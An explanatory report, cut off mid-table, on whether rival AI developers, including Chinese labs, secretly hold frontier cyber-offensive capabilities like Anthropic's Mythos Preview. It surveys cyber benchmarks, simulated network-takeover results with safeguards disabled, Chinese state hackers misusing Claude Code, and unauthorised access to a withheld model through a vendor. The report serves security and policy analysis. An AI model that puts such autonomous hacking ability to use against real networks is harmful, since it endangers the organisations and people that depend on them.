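# Do rival AI developers, including Chinese labs, already hold undisclosed frontier cyber capabilities?

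## What an undisclosed cyber capability is

An undisclosed cyber capability is an ability to find and exploit software flaws, or to attack computer networks, that an AI developer or a state has not made public. It may belong to a secret model, a model that its developer has announced but kept to itself, or a stronger version of a product already on sale. Interest in the subject rose sharply in April 2026, when Anthropic, an American AI developer, announced Claude Mythos Preview and declined to release it generally, largely because of how well it could hack. Observers then asked whether other developers, especially Chinese ones, had equally capable systems that they had not disclosed.

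The answer matters because Anthropic gave the model first to organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had comparable tools. If some attackers already have such tools, that head start is shorter than it looks, or does not exist.

### The Mythos chronology

The model's documented history begins on February 24, 2026, when, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company gave its staff access to an early version. It first held a 24-hour internal review, which it had not done for any earlier model, to gain some assurance that the model would not damage the company's systems. In testing, the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help.

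The public learned of the model by accident on March 26, when Fortune reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files in a publicly searchable data store. One was a draft blog post that described the new model as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". Anthropic confirmed that it was testing such a model with a small group of customers and blamed the exposure on human error in setting up its publishing software. Three days later, Axios reported in *Behind the Curtain* that Anthropic was privately warning senior government officials that the model made large-scale cyberattacks in 2026 much more likely.

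The formal announcement, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), came on April 7. It named eleven partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, that would use Mythos Preview for defensive work. Anthropic also extended access to more than 40 other organisations, committed up to $100 million in usage credits, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on June 2, added about 150 organisations and reported that the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. On October 6, Anthropic announced that the members would move into the "Specialized Access" tier of a broader programme for security professionals.

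Anthropic's staff had the model for 30 days before the leak and 42 days before the announcement. Neither figure is an exact holding time, which runs from when a system reaches a capability inside its developer to when the system is released. The February 24 version was an early one, and partners received a stronger version in April. Nobody outside the company can say on which day the model gained its hacking skill.

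By April 7 many partners had been using the model for several weeks, and Anthropic had been talking to US officials. A capability can therefore be undisclosed to the public while dozens of organisations know of it, which makes long concealment harder for a company that wants outside testers and customers. A website setting ended the secrecy in this case, although Anthropic was also preparing to publish, and outsiders cannot count on that happening again. The case shows that a developer can hold such a system for weeks before outsiders know. It does not show how long a developer could hold one if it intended to stay silent, and it is not evidence that any other developer has done the same.

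### Five things that "already hold" might mean

In the plainest sense, an undisclosed cyber capability is a trained model that only a small circle knows about, as was the case with Anthropic's Mythos between late February and late March. This is the hardest kind of claim for outsiders to check, because they have nothing to test.

A developer may instead announce a model but withhold it. People then know the model exists and argue about how good it is, using the developer's own figures and reports from a few chosen testers as evidence. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7 and has withheld it since. The announcement disclosed the model's hacking skill, even though the model itself was unavailable. If Anthropic had described it only as a coding assistant, that skill would have remained undisclosed even though the public knew about the model.

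In a weakened release, customers can use the model, but the developer has deliberately reduced its offensive skill, for example by leaving cyber material out of its training. The released model's scores understate what the developer could build. They may also understate what it has built, but a developer that removes such material before training may never have made a full-strength version. Filters that block dangerous requests differ because they leave the skill in the model and restrict users' access to it. Anthropic planned such filters for its general releases.

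An undisclosed capability can also be an ordinary model that someone has made stronger with specialised tools, further training or more computing power per task. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests how well models build exploits, which are working code that uses a flaw to do what the software should not allow. Lee and Brumley ran models both in a common plain setup and inside their makers' own command-line tools. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 turned one browser flaw into full control of the target program only when it ran inside OpenAI's tool. That was one flaw out of 41, and Lee and Brumley concluded that such aids mostly save time and money, so this is thin evidence for a large hidden gain from tools. They did not measure what months of further training on security work might add. A group could attempt such training with an open-weight model, one whose internal parameters anyone can download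 and modify, and nobody could tell the result from the model's published scores.

Finally, a state or a criminal group may have access to another party's model. *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, an analysis on the law and policy site Just Security, notes that at least one group got into Mythos without permission through one of Anthropic's vendors. It also describes an earlier campaign in which Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to target about 30 organisations and broke into only a handful. Such access lasts until the owner notices. Nolan reports that Anthropic spent ten days investigating the Claude Code campaign and banned the accounts.

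A developer most clearly "already holds" an undisclosed cyber capability when it has an unannounced model. A developer with a withheld model also qualifies if it has hidden or understated the model's hacking skill, as does one that released a weakened model if a full-strength version exists. A group that has built strong tools around an ordinary model holds the capability too, but searching for a secret model would be the wrong way to find it. Borrowed or stolen access doesn't count, because the owner can end it, unless an intruder copies the model's parameters and can then run the model independently.

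### How testers measure cyber skill

Hacking is several skills, and the main tests measure different ones.

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi et al., 2025) tests whether AI systems can reproduce known software flaws. It uses 1,507 flaws from 188 open-source projects, all found by Google's automated bug-hunting service and later repaired by the projects' maintainers. The AI system receives a written description of the flaw and the program's code from before the repair, and must produce an input that triggers the flaw. A program checks that the input crashes the old version but not the repaired one. When the paper was written, the best systems succeeded about a fifth of the time. Anthropic reported 83% for Mythos Preview in April 2026, against 67% for its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

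A high score on this test means less than it seems to. The flaws are memory errors, mostly in programs written in C and C++, and a crash proves that a flaw is real but not that an attacker could do anything useful with it. The system is also given a description of each flaw, so the test doesn't measure whether it could notice the problem on its own. Scores depend heavily on how testers run a model. Letting GPT-5 reason at length before acting raised its score from 7.7% to 22.0%. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI judges that the test is close to exhausted, because about 5% of the descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw and probably more are defective. Following a later note from Anthropic, the review also lists Opus 4.6 at 74%, seven points above the earlier figure for the same model.

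ExploitBench goes further than CyberGym. Lee and Brumley took 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in Chrome and several other browsers, and left the browser's normal defences on. The model receives the flaw and its repair. The benchmark measures its progress through 16 ranked capabilities, from reaching the faulty code, through causing a crash, to running code of its choosing on the target. Automatic checks with random values confirm most of the higher-ranked capabilities, so a model cannot pass those checks by falsely claiming success. Each attempt ends after 300 turns, each consisting of one round of reasoning and one action.

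The eight publicly available models in the study reached the faulty code on nearly every flaw and often caused a crash. On one class of flaw, several went a little further and gained limited control of memory inside the engine's protective barrier. Of the eight, only GPT-5.5 got past that barrier, on a single flaw, and it reached the top rung there only with OpenAI's own tool. Mythos Preview reached the top rung on 18 of the 41 flaws. The public leaderboard lists 21, which The Decoder attributes to occasional hints the model received in those runs. Anthropic ran the Claude models for the leaderboard itself and gave the transcripts to the benchmark's creators, who verified them. This is weaker evidence than a fully independent test but much stronger than a company's unverified claim.

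A real intrusion requires linking many such feats across a network, so testers measure this ability on a cyber range, which is a simulated computer network. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which examines advanced models, often before their release, built a range called "The Last Ones". It simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from a first survey to complete takeover, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6.

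The range is an easy target in some respects. It has no human defenders and few defensive tools, and actions that would set off alarms carry no penalty. AISI therefore limited its conclusion to small, weakly defended networks that the attacker can already access. The result is also an underestimate in one respect, because AISI capped each attempt at 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) and Mythos Preview was still improving at the cap. Someone who spent more on tokens might get better results from the same model.

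All of these tests require access to the model. A system its developer has never mentioned has no score on any of them, so anyone estimating its strength has to rely on the developer's released models and indirect signs.

### The dispute over Mythos's abilities

Some sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated, noting among other things that GPT-5.5 scored about as well on a range of tests and that its launch had brought no catastrophe. Epoch AI's review, published on June 11, is the most thorough attempt to settle the matter from public evidence. Its main step is to split Anthropic's claim into two abilities, finding a flaw and building an exploit for it.

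The review supports Anthropic's position on exploits. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into one index and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Part of the disagreement came from confusion over versions. An early checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a saved state of the model in training) was close to GPT-5.5, but the version that Glasswing partners received in April was clearly better. Many of the first comparisons also used tests on which both models scored near the maximum, which hid the gap.

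The seven-month figure deserves limited weight because its interval is wide and much of the jump comes from four sources. Anthropic designed one of them, a test, and ran its own models on another, a benchmark. But a third source is UK AISI's ranges, in which Anthropic has no role.

The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, publicly recorded high-severity and critical flaws exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. A much better model could explain the increase, but so could a company's provision of up to $100 million in credits for searching. Earlier models, given the same money, might have found many of the same flaws. The startup AISLE claims that even small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, although recognising a flaw is easier than finding it unaided in a large program.

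The sceptics' clearest example is curl, a heavily audited code library whose maintainers had reportedly used several AI scanners before Glasswing. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier AI systems were already very good at finding flaws. But curl is only one project, and it had been checked so thoroughly that there may have been little left for any tool to find. Overall, the review concludes that Mythos Preview's advantage in discovery probably lies in raising fewer false alarms and better identifying which flaws are serious, both of which save a lot of human labour.

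If models from before April could already find many flaws, a rival with enough money could search software for weaknesses on a large scale without a secret system. Mythos Preview stood out for its ability to turn flaws into working exploits and carry an attack through a network. A claim that someone had secretly matched it in April is therefore mostly a claim about those two abilities.

### Why a claim of parity needs a date

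"Mythos-level" means matching what Mythos Preview did on cyber tests in April 2026. This standard is slightly imprecise, because the model improved without a new name or release. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a follow-up to its first evaluation, reports that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 for the earlier checkpoint. In 3 of 10 attempts, the newer checkpoint also completed a second range that the earlier one had failed to complete.

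The frontier, meaning the best AI systems known at a given date, has moved much further. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks leading models could reliably complete, measured by how long they take a human, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that pace the length would roughly triple between April and December, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both exceeded the trend.

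On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results on the institute's hardest range to date, a network with stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models in the title took over the network in every completed run, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), the range took five months to design, build and secure, and a model solved it the first time the institute used it. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra lasted 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The Jakarta Post gives a time of just over five hours, which may describe a single run.

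The testers got these results after switching off the models' safeguards, so the public versions would behave differently. No human defenders were watching, the network was small and had no cloud services, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than the designers intended. The institute still regards the results as a lower bound on the models' abilities, because the models did original security research of a kind it had not seen in its earlier ranges. It has not yet reported how any other company's models perform on Zero Energy, so the gap between Mythos Preview and the Astra models on that range is unknown.

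A developer that secretly reached Mythos's level in May 2026 would have been within weeks of the best announced system. One that reached it in December would have equalled a model from the spring and would probably be well behind OpenAI. Commentators can describe both as having "matched Mythos", so a claim has to be more specific before it can be checked against evidence. An example is the claim that, by a stated month, a named developer had a system that could finish The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts under UK AISI's conditions.

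## Three views of what rival developers may be holding

People who follow Chinese AI disagree about whether a developer there already has a Mythos-level system. Some think the models Chinese companies release show nearly everything those companies can do, so a large hidden lead is unlikely. Others think a secret system is more likely than people assume. Still others say outsiders cannot tell, because they would see the same thing whether a system was well hidden or did not exist. They all reason from how companies and governments usually behave, and none claims to have seen a secret model.

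### The case that releases show nearly everything

The best Chinese models trail the leading American ones by about seven months, or slightly more, according to *China's own Mythos is coming* (2026), a Financial Times opinion piece by the senior fellow for China and emerging technologies at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. The piece argues that America therefore has about seven months to strengthen its digital infrastructure before Chinese AI can breach it. Epoch AI, which compares released models, also puts the average gap since 2023 at about seven months.

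The seven-month estimate is based on released models, so it holds only if Chinese companies are not withholding much better ones. Seven months from April 2026 is November, so anyone who accepts the estimate should think a hidden Mythos-level system unlikely in the spring or summer, but should expect a Chinese developer to be close to one by the end of the year.

The article's explanation for the lag also counts against a hidden lead. Chinese companies train on American chips and rely on distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. The author argues that they would trail by years without American and allied technology. Distillation requires access to the stronger model, and Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public. In an April piece translated in ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, Founder Park, a Chinese outlet for startup founders, also argued that once the best AI is no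 longer on public sale, trailing labs cannot distill it and will struggle even to find out how it works.

Rivals might still have learned something from the announcement itself, because knowing that something is possible makes it easier to copy. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how several labs built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, sometimes with several times less computing power. But it concludes that such copying is probably not enough for trailing labs to catch up.

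Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations found support for the seven-month estimate in DeepSeek V4, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in late April. His *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) notes that DeepSeek's own technical paper puts the model about three to six months behind the best. The company also admitted that it lacked the chips to offer the larger version to most customers. DeepSeek would therefore seem to have few chips to spare for a secret project, but it could also be short of them because it is using them to train a bigger model.

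Chinese labs have a commercial reason to publish. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee in April that Chinese firms care most about getting their models adopted, at home and abroad. In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D* (2026), he describes companies that release open-weight models with detailed technical reports and win users because the models are good and nearly free. A lab that competes this way gains little from a model it doesn't release. However, Chan was describing commercial developers, and he also told the committee that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for offensive and defensive purposes.

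Aqib Zakaria, a staff writer at the China newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk, explains in the July 2026 episode *Kimi and Xi* why the state would find it hard to keep a company's model from being released. He doubts that Chinese regulators test models for hacking skill, so the developer would have to tell officials that its new model was different, and they would have to believe it. They would then have to take control of the model, which Zakaria considers a complete reversal of the government's current message. President Xi Jinping had just praised openness in a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Throughout, the company would be losing money because it couldn't sell the model.

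Zakaria was talking about a future model, but any secret state programme that took over a private lab's work would have had to go through similar steps. He also cites two recent releases, neither of which seemed to have faced close official scrutiny. Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu, released GLM-5.2 after the Mythos announcement, and Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 in July. His colleague Lily Ottinger, who had visited Chinese labs, came away thinking that their researchers would make models exactly as safe as the law required and give safety no further thought. Such labs would be unlikely to hold back a dangerous model voluntarily.

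Some Chinese insiders think the hidden models are American. Tang Jie, Z.ai's co-founder and chief scientist, said that America's lead might be growing because its companies keep many of their models private. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reports his view that published test results don't cover these private models, while Chinese developers have released many of their most capable ones. Tang is well placed to judge his own company and probably its close competitors, but he may know nothing about work inside a ministry.

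Others have simpler reasons to doubt that China is close. Pukar Hamal, who runs the American firm SecurityPal AI, says China lacks the most advanced chips and enough data. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* judges that the best Chinese models are unlikely to match Mythos 5, Anthropic's later restricted model, in the near term. It adds that these Chinese models can reportedly do most of what Fable 5, the version for general use, can do.

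These arguments are strong for companies that depend on users and investors, but weaker for a group that answers to the security services and doesn't need customers.

### The case for a secret system

Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, calls it arrogant to assume that the best AI systems must be American. In Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, he says of the Chinese that it is "quite possible they have things privately that are really, really good". His warning against complacency is fair, but the quoted remarks contain no evidence that such private systems exist.

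In May 2026, Claudia Plattner, who heads Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, told German lawmakers in a private meeting that several Chinese companies had stopped updating models they used to publish openly and might be continuing the work privately. Three lawmakers described the meeting to Politico, and other outlets picked up its report, including the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 in *China ar putea dezvolta în secret propriul "Mythos"*. Cybersecurity Italia's *La Cina lavora al suo Mythos?* identifies the lawmakers' committee as the Bundestag's digital committee and names Alibaba among the companies that worried Plattner.

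Plattner said only that these companies seemed close to Mythos-like systems, not that they had them. Her agency had not been able to test Mythos and relied on British and American colleagues for information about it. A company may also stop publishing a model so it can charge for it, and Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's host, says some Chinese developers have closed their models for that reason. The launch of Kimi K3 two months later showed that at least one leading lab was still willing to release its best work.

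The most developed argument comes from Irene Zhang, another ChinaTalk staff writer. In *China's Mythos Moment*, a July ChinaTalk article written with Schneider, Zakaria and Ottinger, she says she thinks a secret model is more likely than people assume. Xi's Shanghai speech called for technical monitoring, early warning of risks and emergency response. A month earlier, Zhou Haibing, a vice minister at the state planning commission, had paraphrased Xi's message as controlling risks and strengthening prevention. Zhang reads this as a sign that Beijing expects regulators to stop dangers before they spread. She thinks releasing a powerful hacking model and dealing with the results later would go against the instincts of a deeply conservative government, and she expects officials and labs to do most of their bargaining over such models in private.

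China has also kept strategic projects secret before. "Two Bombs, One Satellite", the Cold War programme that produced the country's nuclear weapons, missiles and first satellite, was highly classified in its early years, and the state kept some of its researchers from speaking publicly about their work for decades. Under the Third Front, another Mao-era project, the government built secret cities in remote western regions to hide its defence industry from the Americans and the Soviets. Zhang argues that if Beijing believes AI will shape national power as nuclear weapons did, it is probably already tempted to do the same with AI.

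She thinks a model would in many ways be easier to hide than a mine or a factory. No researcher has a confident estimate of how much computing power China has. Satellite images can show a data centre, but not which chips are inside or how heavily they are used. So many Chinese companies are training and running AI that a secret system could sit in an ordinary data centre without attracting attention.

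On the podcast, Zhang answered the objection that China would lose foreign users if it kept models secret. She said China has many labs, so if the state took one company's best model, Z.ai, Alibaba or ByteDance would eventually reach the same level. The benefit to national security, she said, might outweigh a short-term commercial loss. But by the same reasoning, the state would lose its exclusive capability once another lab published a comparable model. To keep its advantage, it would have to restrict one developer after another.

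Zhang also doubts Zakaria's claim that officials would not recognise an unusual model. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, may not formally test for hacking skill, but she believes it is in close contact with the labs and has some idea of what they are about to release. She also sees a possible sign of secret systems in a CAC guidance document from October 2025. In it, the CAC tells government agencies not to put secrets into AI models that are not "secrets-informed", in her translation, which implies that some models are. This is thin evidence for a powerful hidden model, because the wording would fit an ordinary model that officials had approved for classified papers on a closed network just as well.

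Her own main doubt is about who would staff a secret project. China has few star AI researchers, they know one another, and many have spent time abroad. Beijing is probably wary of bringing some of them into secret work, but it arguably has nobody else. She therefore imagines the state partly absorbing an existing company instead of building a hidden laboratory from scratch. The company could keep its staff in place and its public products running, so fewer people would vanish from view, though more people would be near the secret.

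The historical comparison both helps and hurts her case. Both programmes show that the Chinese state can keep large projects quiet when it wants to, but not how often it tries, or whether it could do so inside private companies that poach one another's employees and sell to foreigners. The weapons programme, by contrast, was run by the state from the start. On the other hand, a nuclear programme leads to a test explosion, which is hard to hide and which a government seeking a deterrent wants others to notice. A hacking model could be useful for years without any such event.

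### The case that outsiders cannot tell

Axios lists China's progress toward frontier models among the biggest unknowns in AI security. The argument for leaving the question open is that outsiders would see no release, test score or announcement whether a developer had a perfectly guarded secret system or no such system at all. Zhang partly agrees, since she thinks the state would most likely keep a powerful Chinese model secret, "even though we won't find out".

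Public claims do not settle the question either. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security company Qihoo 360, said in June that his firm had built tools to rival Mythos, one of which had already flagged 3,432 flaws. The Decoder's *Chinese cybersecurity firm builds AI tools to rival Mythos* points out that nobody can check this without independent tests. In the same speech, Zhou put the best Chinese models 20 to 30 percent behind the most capable Western ones, but he did not say what the percentage measured. He said his company made up the difference with automated tools and security expertise, which would mean it had strengthened an ordinary model rather than built a secret one.

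It may also get harder to find out. Founder Park expected AI companies to become more secretive inside as they tried to stop leaks.

But if secrets sometimes leak, silence is some evidence that there is no secret. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a hidden project had a 10 percent chance of being exposed in any month. It would have about a 53 percent chance (0.9 to the sixth power) of staying hidden for six months. A project that did not exist could not be exposed, so six months without a leak would roughly halve the odds that the project was real. If the monthly chance were 1 percent, a real project would stay hidden for six months about 94 percent of the time, and silence would barely change the odds.

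Nobody has measured how often secret AI projects leak, and the known leaks are a poor guide because they leave out the secrets that were kept. Fortune learned of Mythos from a badly configured website. OODA Loop's *ByteDance targets mega AI model nearing Anthropic's Mythos* reports that three people with knowledge of the project disclosed that ByteDance was training a model with as many as 10 trillion parameters, about three times the size of Kimi K3. The training was at an early stage, so outsiders heard about the model long before it could be tested or released. Both were commercial projects, and a state programme with vetted staff might leak much less often.

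### ChinaTalk's forecasts for a future Chinese model

Four ChinaTalk writers tried to predict what would happen once a Chinese lab reached Mythos's level. They imagined a model called GLM 6, made by Z.ai, and described three possible outcomes.

In an open release, Z.ai publishes the model for anyone to download, as it did with earlier ones. Security experts find out within days how well it can hack. By then the model can't be recalled, so Beijing lets the release stand and checks later models more strictly.

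Under staged access, the CAC announces a Chinese version of Project Glasswing. Ministries and large state-owned companies get the model first and use it to repair their own systems, while the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence service, searches for flaws it can use abroad. No official wants to be blamed for what happens after a release, so the evaluation drags on. Z.ai eventually offers a weakened version for download and sells access to the stronger model.

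State secrecy begins with a rule that companies must report major updates to the government and give it exclusive access for as long as it wants. The government keeps the full model. Z.ai gets a lucrative contract and releases a version with weaker hacking skills, while outsiders hear only rumours about the full model.

The writers gave these odds:

| Writer | Open release | Staged access | State secrecy |
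|---|---|---|---|
| Aqib Zakaria | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Jordan Schneider | 20% | 65% | 15% |
| Lily Ottinger | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| Irene Zhang | 30% | 25% | 45% |

On the podcast, Schneider said that he, Ottinger and Zakaria had each given the secrecy scenario a 15 percent chance, but that figure is the average of their three written estimates. He had also put the scenarios to several AI models. DeepSeek's model gave secrecy a 30 percent chance and Kimi gave it 45 percent, but those answers are not evidence of what officials plan.

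Schneider thinks Xi learned from his earlier crackdown on technology companies that the state alone cannot be relied on to produce breakthroughs. Schneider therefore expects tighter rules and small state shareholdings instead of nationalisation. But he doubts that Beijing would give away a first-rate hacking tool, because the benefits of openness are spread thinly while the security services would feel the harm directly. Ottinger thinks secrecy is unlikely, partly because private labs have done so well without the state. She also thinks some leaders want Chinese developers to have the best tools.

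Two outside specialists also expected staged access in ChinaTalk's interview *China’s Mythos Moment*, which has the same title as the article. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI regulation at the Carnegie Endowment, said developers already submit test results to the CAC before a release and let it access the model on their own servers, but historically have not had to hand over the parameters. Most of the tests cover political and social content, and he expects the CAC to add hacking tests. If a model suddenly jumped to Mythos's level, he thinks the government would use it first, then selected companies, then everyone else. Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected, also expects a delay so that banks and public infrastructure can make repairs first.

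Sheehan mentions that in 2023, while regulators were writing their first rules for generative AI, Chinese companies held up releases for three to six months. A developer could therefore have an unreleased model for half a year because of paperwork, without running a secret programme.

All the ChinaTalk figures are estimates of how Beijing would treat such a model if a Chinese lab had built one, not of the chance that one exists. The article opens with the prediction that a Chinese lab will develop one "soon", and Schneider said on the podcast that Kimi K3 was still below Mythos's level. Estimating the chance of a hidden model would also require the probability that a lab had already succeeded. If that were 20 percent, for example, Zakaria's figure would give a 2 percent chance of a model locked away by the state, and Zhang's would give 9 percent.

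### Where the views part

Everyone in this debate can see the same test scores, but those scores cover only models that someone has been able to test. The measured lag is the time between the releases of two models with similar scores, while the actual lag is the time between the dates when their developers first had the capability. These lags differ if one developer holds its model longer before release. If a Chinese model came out seven months after an equally capable American one, and the American developer had held its model for two months before release, the Chinese developer would have needed to hold its own for nine months to have had the capability as early. Those who treat releases as a good guide to capability find that implausible for a company that needs customers, but Zhang can imagine it for a company under state control.

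They also disagree about which side is holding more back. Tang Jie thinks the Americans are, while Plattner worried that the Chinese had started holding back. A new Chinese release might not settle this, because in ChinaTalk's scenarios for both staged access and state secrecy, Z.ai ends up offering the public a weakened model. From outside, that model could look like the ordinary product of a lab that was still behind.

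A secret project might leave traces even if nobody published anything. It needs chips and skilled people, and somebody may talk. In Zhang's own story of a successful secret, part of the crucial meeting leaks to the press, and governments and companies in less prepared countries later suffer a wave of attacks of uncertain origin. Someone who thinks outsiders cannot tell whether such projects exist would reply that hackers with ordinary tools also attack weak targets, and that researchers change jobs for many reasons.

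The last disagreement is over what governments and companies want others to believe. *Mutually assured disruption?* (Shen, 2026) reports Zhou Hongyi's argument that China cannot leave a "cyber nuclear weapon" in American hands alone. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2 was as good as Mythos at finding software flaws, at about a sixth of the cost, according to Kıbrıs Manşet's *Çin, yapay zeka tabanlı "siber nükleer silahı" olduğunu iddia etti* (2026), a Turkish-language account that draws on The Independent. No Western company had verified either firm's claims. James Griffiths, formerly of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, saw the nuclear language as a power play to warn off the United States.

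Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, reports that in September Chen Yixin, the head of China's intelligence agency, the MSS, named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking, though he did not accuse anyone of using them against China. His warning is consistent with China being behind and worried, but also with China having a comparable system and preferring to talk about someone else's. Whether a state would disclose such a system depends partly on its aims. To deter rivals, it has to persuade them that it has the capability, even if it does not, but if it wants to spy, it has good reason to keep quiet, because targets who knew about the tool would fix their software sooner.

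## How far behind released Chinese models test

Chinese models released in mid-2026 did about as well on government hacking tests as American models four to seven months older. Private testers have reported very different gaps, and a few have ranked a Chinese model ahead of the American ones. All of these comparisons are between released models, so they leave out any models that developers had but hadn't released.

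### The government tests of GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi K3

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, gives the most detailed estimate. The institute tested two open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography, attacks on websites and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). The easiest 18 suit someone with a technical background and little security experience, while the hardest eight usually require a specialist with more than ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

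The institute then looked for closed models with similar scores and counted the months between release dates. GLM-5.2, from June, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The gap was wider on The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier for hacking. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. UK AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to follow a long plan. UK AISI also puts less weight on these results than on the short tasks, because it has only a few simulated networks to test on.

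From these results the institute concluded that the best open models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. In June, Andrew Strait, an official at the institute, had put the gap at perhaps five to seven months, according to *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026). Chinese developers had been much further behind in 2025, when CAISI tested DeepSeek V3.1 on Cybench, a set of hacking-competition problems. The model scored 40% and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 74%, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study*.

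The four-month lag measures only how long before June the best closed models were at GLM-5.2's level. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then made some of the largest jumps UK AISI had ever recorded, and the institute says its figure does not predict whether open models will repeat them. It would therefore be a mistake to add four months to April and expect a Chinese model to match Mythos in August.

In May, CAISI (2026) had estimated a longer lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro, at about eight months. That estimate covers the model's general abilities, so it doesn't contradict UK AISI's estimate of five months on short hacking tasks.

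On July 23, a week after Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint test, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They ran the American models with safeguards switched off to measure their full capability. On ExploitBench, which tests building exploits for Chrome's V8 engine, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and GLM-5.2 24.4%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. Kimi K3 did not reach the highest level, running code of its choosing on the target, on any of the 41 flaws, compared with an average of 20 for the leading American models.

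On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

These July comparisons are with the newest American models. Kimi K3 looks closer to Mythos Preview's April results, but still short of them. On the same range, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished three of ten attempts, while Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps. With so few attempts, Kimi K3's one success and Mythos Preview's three could easily reflect the same underlying success rate. The gap is clearer on ExploitBench, where Mythos Preview reached the top rung on 18 flaws and Kimi K3 reached it on none.

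An attacker who can retry loses less by using the weaker model than these figures suggest. If Kimi K3's true success rate were one in ten and Mythos Preview's were three in ten, ten attempts with Kimi K3 would give about a 65% chance of at least one complete takeover, compared with about 66% for three attempts with Mythos Preview. On a real network, though, each failed attempt could alert the defenders.

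The institutes call their assessment preliminary. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited them to a few tests. Their overall estimate of Kimi K3's hacking skill is based on ExploitBench alone, so it is less certain than their estimates for other models.

### GLM-5.3 and the claim of a match

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company trained it specifically to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, and delayed the downloadable version by two weeks to work on safety.

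By the end of October, four organisations had published results for GLM-5.3. Z.ai released its own scores, which nobody had independently verified, according to Baptista and Chen. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* adds details of a timed test, ExploitGym. CAISI followed on September 17, judging GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

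Anthropic went further on September 29, writing in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) that models about as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived". In October the security research firm Irregular published a fourth set of results, from simulated multi-stage attacks.

| Test | Tester | GLM-5.3 | American model |
|---|---|---|---|
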